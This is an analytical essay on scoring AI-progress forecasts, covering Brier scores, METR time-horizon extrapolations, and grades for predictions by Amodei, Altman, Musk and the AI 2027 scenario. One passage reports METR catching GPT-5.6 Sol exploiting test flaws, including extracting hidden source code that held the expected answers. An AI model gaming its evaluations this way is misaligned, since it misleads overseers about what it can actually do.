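The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

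A forecaster who gives a milestone a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by giving the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they claim to be certain instead, their expected score worsens to 0.30, because they have a 30% chance of scoring 1.

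A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a good forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. The average over many questions is better evidence, if the questions don't all depend on the same thing. Ten deadlines that all assume rapid progress in coding are closer to one test than to ten. Comparisons between forecasters are also fairer when they answer the same questions, because anyone can get a good average by choosing easy ones.

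### When will the time horizon reach 40 hours?

One checkable version of the claim that AI will soon be able to do a week's work is that METR will publish a time horizon of at least 40 hours at an 80% success rate. In May 2026, METR's highest figure at that success rate was about 3.1 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 40 hours from there would take log₂(40/3.1), or about 3.7, doublings.

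| Length of each doubling | Months from 3.1 to 40 hours | 40 hours reached | Months until the curve blows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 25.8 | July 2028 | never |
| 4 months | 14.8 | August 2027 | never |
| 4 months, then 0.93 times the last | 13.5 | June 2027 | 60 |
| 4 months, then 0.76 times the last | 10.7 | end of March 2027 | 17 |

The factor of 0.76 comes from the 19-month example, where ε is 0.39, and the factor of 0.93 corresponds to an ε of 0.1. Moving the blow-up from 60 months away to 17 brings the 40-hour date forward by less than three months, while changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays it by eleven months. Acceleration has little time to build up over so few doublings, so most of the effort in judging this deadline should go into measuring the present doubling time.

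That number is uncertain. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon would reach 40 hours in June 2027 if it kept doubling every 109 days, and around 1 April if it doubled every 89 days. The April date is within days of the date given by the fastest curve in the table, which has a blow-up. Reaching 40 hours next spring would therefore not show whether the horizon was doubling at a constant rate or following a curve with a blow-up.

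The Epoch Capabilities Index provides another estimate. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to about five points on the index. The 3.7 doublings would then correspond to about 18 points, which would take around 16 months at Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year. The two methods use some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

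It is often easier to work backwards from a deadline to the growth rate it requires, then judge how likely growth that fast is. Counting from May, the horizon would have to double every 2.1 months to reach 40 hours by the end of 2026, every 3.7 months for the end of June 2027, and every 5.4 months for the end of 2027.

Growth could slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a forum post from early that year, predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable part of the computing budget. To allow for this, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that the doubling time averages 5.4 months or less until the end of 2027. METR also has to publish a figure that it trusts for a time horizon of that length, which might have an 80% chance too. If the two are independent, the forecast for the end of 2027 should be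 64%. The second condition is easy to forget, and here it lowers the forecast by 16 percentage points.

### Whether anyone could measure 40 hours

METR warns about values above 16 hours because its suite had few tasks that long. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that there were only five out of 228, so a few successes or failures can change the result a lot. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the figure for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee adds that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

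Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such runs, and METR considered none of these estimates reliable. That range spans more than four and a half doublings, which is wider than the range from 3.1 to 40 hours.

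METR published a new measurement of AI capabilities on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

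The 40-hour milestone still appears to be ahead. Faisal gives no success rate, and METR's best-known figures use 50%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the working week is a 50% figure and the same ratio holds, the 80% horizon is now about 7.3 hours. Reaching 40 hours at 80% would then take two and a half more doublings, or about nine months at the reported pace, which again gives August 2027. If a forecast said only "a week's work", without a success rate, its defenders could already claim it had been met.

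Reaching the milestone would also mean less than the phrase suggests. METR's original tasks are tidier than real work, and the human times are based on people new to the job. The new tasks include designing AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the older tasks were too artificial, and the sample of people who supplied the human times too small and too biased, for the chart to be much evidence about replacing workers. If the human times are too long by a constant factor, the doubling time is unaffected but the milestone comes later. For example, if people who know the work well would be ten times as fast, the milestone would need 3.3 more doublings, or another 13 months at four months each.

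Naam would measure real work instead. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released, Naam estimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and about nine minutes inside Google. Going from 16 minutes to 40 hours takes 7.2 doublings. If each doubling took four months, starting in October 2026, AI would reach 40 hours in March 2029, or later at the slower pace Naam sees in real work. METR's measure is still better for comparing models, because every model attempts the same tasks.

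### Amodei and 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The six months ended on 10 September 2025. Amodei gave no probability and did not say whose code he meant.

The 90% prediction failed if it meant all the world's code. Nobody counts that code, but Google estimated that autumn that AI's share of its own new code was about half. The worldwide share is very unlikely to have been 90% when a leading AI company was at half.

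Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, saying that it had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers accepted into the company's shared code base in May 2026. Unless the actual share was above 90%, Anthropic as a whole had still not met the forecast eight months after the deadline. Both statements could be true if Amodei was referring to particular teams, or was counting code that AI drafted and people later rewrote or threw away.

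The forecast therefore missed on every reading an outsider can check, but it was still a better guide than expecting nothing to change. Anthropic says Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of 10% for the following year would have been much further off than Amodei's 90%.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and said the company might fail completely. Unlike Amodei, he named a month and admitted uncertainty, but he didn't give a test for what would count as an intern.

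OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, based on its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. By that definition, the company was on time. But it published the definition and measurements together with the announcement, and no one outside the company has assessed them.

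OpenAI's later figures show why the words "under human direction" matter. *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November update, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Help Net Security had reported in September that people stepped in on more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed successfully. Anyone who took "intern" to mean a system that can work alone for days would say the deadline was missed.

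That seems too strict, since human interns need help as well. A fairer test would compare agents with human interns given the same tasks and the same amount of supervision, but no one, including OpenAI, appears to have published such a comparison. The choice of tasks could also determine whether a company passes the test, since agents succeeded alone on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

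The Russian technology report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder tasks, the success rates and Naam's estimate of how slowly real work is changing both understate the progress. The report also says that researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't count against the intern, since nobody expected it to supply the main ideas, but it will matter for OpenAI's next deadline, a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could avoid a dispute over that deadline by publishing the test for it now.

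### Musk and the smartest human

In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." The deadline was the end of 2025. "Probably" implies a chance above 50%, but "smarter" is hard to judge.

If the word covers every kind of thinking that people do for a living, the forecast was wrong. Even much newer systems fall short of that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees. Models a year older cannot have been better than every person at such work.

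On a narrow enough reading, the forecast was true before Musk made it, because computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s. That reading is useless for grading because the forecast could not have failed. There are readings in between, such as an average over many school and professional exams, and some might favour Musk. He did not choose one, so the fairest grade uses the ordinary sense of the words. If "probably" meant 60%, the Brier score is 0.36, and if it meant 90%, the score is 0.81.

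In January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He had changed the date but described the event as loosely as before, so people will presumably argue again about what "smarter" means.

### Grading many forecasts at once

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities it had forecast for 2025 had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a later grading, the figure was about 75%.

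When *AI 2027* appeared, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was about 64%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the end of August 2025. During that month, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the best score was 75%. Models had gained 11 of the 21 predicted points, so their pace on that test was 52% of the predicted pace.

When a forecast milestone is close, somewhat slower progress delays it by a fairly short time. *AI 2027* placed the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at a steady 65% of the forecast pace, the wait becomes 35 months and ends in March 2028, a year late. At 75%, it ends in October 2027.

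Graders can disagree even about what the scenario predicted. Another commenter in tdo's thread took the chart's accelerating curve to predict an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and saw GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. The parameters in *Timelines Forecast* give only a little over an hour for that date. METR's best figure five months later was still below four hours, so the chart's value was clearly too high, but the same evidence is much weaker against the written parameters.

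On another measure, AI development may be ahead of the scenario. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which Zvi considers several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". The evidence for this assessment is harder to check than a benchmark score. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important data from their report as commercially sensitive. The low end of METR's range also matches the high end of Greenblatt's.

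Forecasting panels have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) about AI results up to 2025. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models reached on several other tests. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

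These questions are too few and too closely related to show that experts always underestimate AI. Most of them concern benchmarks, where scores have risen faster than performance at real work. But the questions do show that cautious forecasts can be wrong. Doubling every AI forecaster's waiting time would have moved Musk's and Amodei's forecasts in the right direction but made the panel's worse.

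Records of older predictions are less helpful for judging near-term deadlines. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which the prediction was made. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the study's well-known finding that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering is still a good reason to distrust a round "twenty years". It is less relevant to a forecast for next year that names a benchmark, because the forecaster can follow the measurements as they come in and will still be around to answer for the result.

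### What a single missed date proves

How much critics should change their minds when a deadline passes without the event depends on the probability the forecaster had given. Critics often conclude that the event must be far off.

Suppose someone considers two views of AI progress equally likely. A milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the deadline on the fast view and a 5% chance on the slow view, so the chance of a miss is 40% on the fast view and 95% on the slow one. After a miss, the probability of the fast view falls from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%, which weakens it substantially but is far from refuting it. If the milestone's chances had been only 10% on the fast view and 1% on the slow view, the miss would lower the fast view's probability from 50% to just 48%. If a milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that is therefore almost no evidence against forecasts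 that put it in the 2030s.

A verdict of "missed" doesn't show how long the delay was, which also matters. Amodei's figure for his own company was some months late, though the milestone itself may have been close. A possible delay also affects how people should prepare. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi warns against plans that assume there is time beyond 2027, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events don't come in 2027.

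Missed milestones add up as evidence against the fast view, which is easy to overlook when each miss is explained away separately. If the fast view gives a 60% chance to each of three milestones and all three fail to appear on time, its probability in the example falls from 50% to 7%. This calculation treats the milestones as independent, so the drop would be too steep if one common cause delayed them all.

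### Making "time stretches near the end" testable

Forecasters can't excuse a missed deadline by saying that time stretches as the singularity approaches, so every deadline near the end must slip. They named a calendar date, and that date stays the same even if more happens, or more doublings occur, in each month. Forecast medians can also move later without any slowdown, but they do so for events that have nothing to do with a singularity.

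Anyone who believes in a further effect has to name in advance the quantity that is speeding up, the date that will slip anyway, and how far it will slip. For example, they could predict in December 2026 that by December 2027, METR's doubling time on a fixed set of tasks will have fallen below three months, but the AI Futures Project's median date for a superhuman AI researcher, with the same definition and conditions, will have moved at least a year later.

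If progress is slower than expected, the doubling time should lengthen and the date should move later. If progress is speeding up and forecasters respond in the usual way, the doubling time should shrink and the date should move earlier. Only a shorter doubling time together with a later date would favour the stretching view. Even then, the explanation might instead be that research depends on skills METR's tasks barely measure, such as choosing what to work on. Someone who holds the stretching view would have to say how to tell the two explanations apart, perhaps by predicting that progress on judgement-heavy tasks will also speed up.

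Someone who expects critical slowing down before a singularity would have to name the variable that slows, show that it recovers more and more slowly from disturbances, and give a latest date for it to speed up again. Without that date, both a slow year and a fast year would count as signs that the singularity is near.

Each side should also attach a probability to the December 2027 prediction. Suppose the believer gives it a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it fails, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.36 and 0.0025. If it comes true, they are 0.16 and 0.90. A believer who refuses every such bet in advance but explains each missed deadline afterwards has made no prediction about AI.
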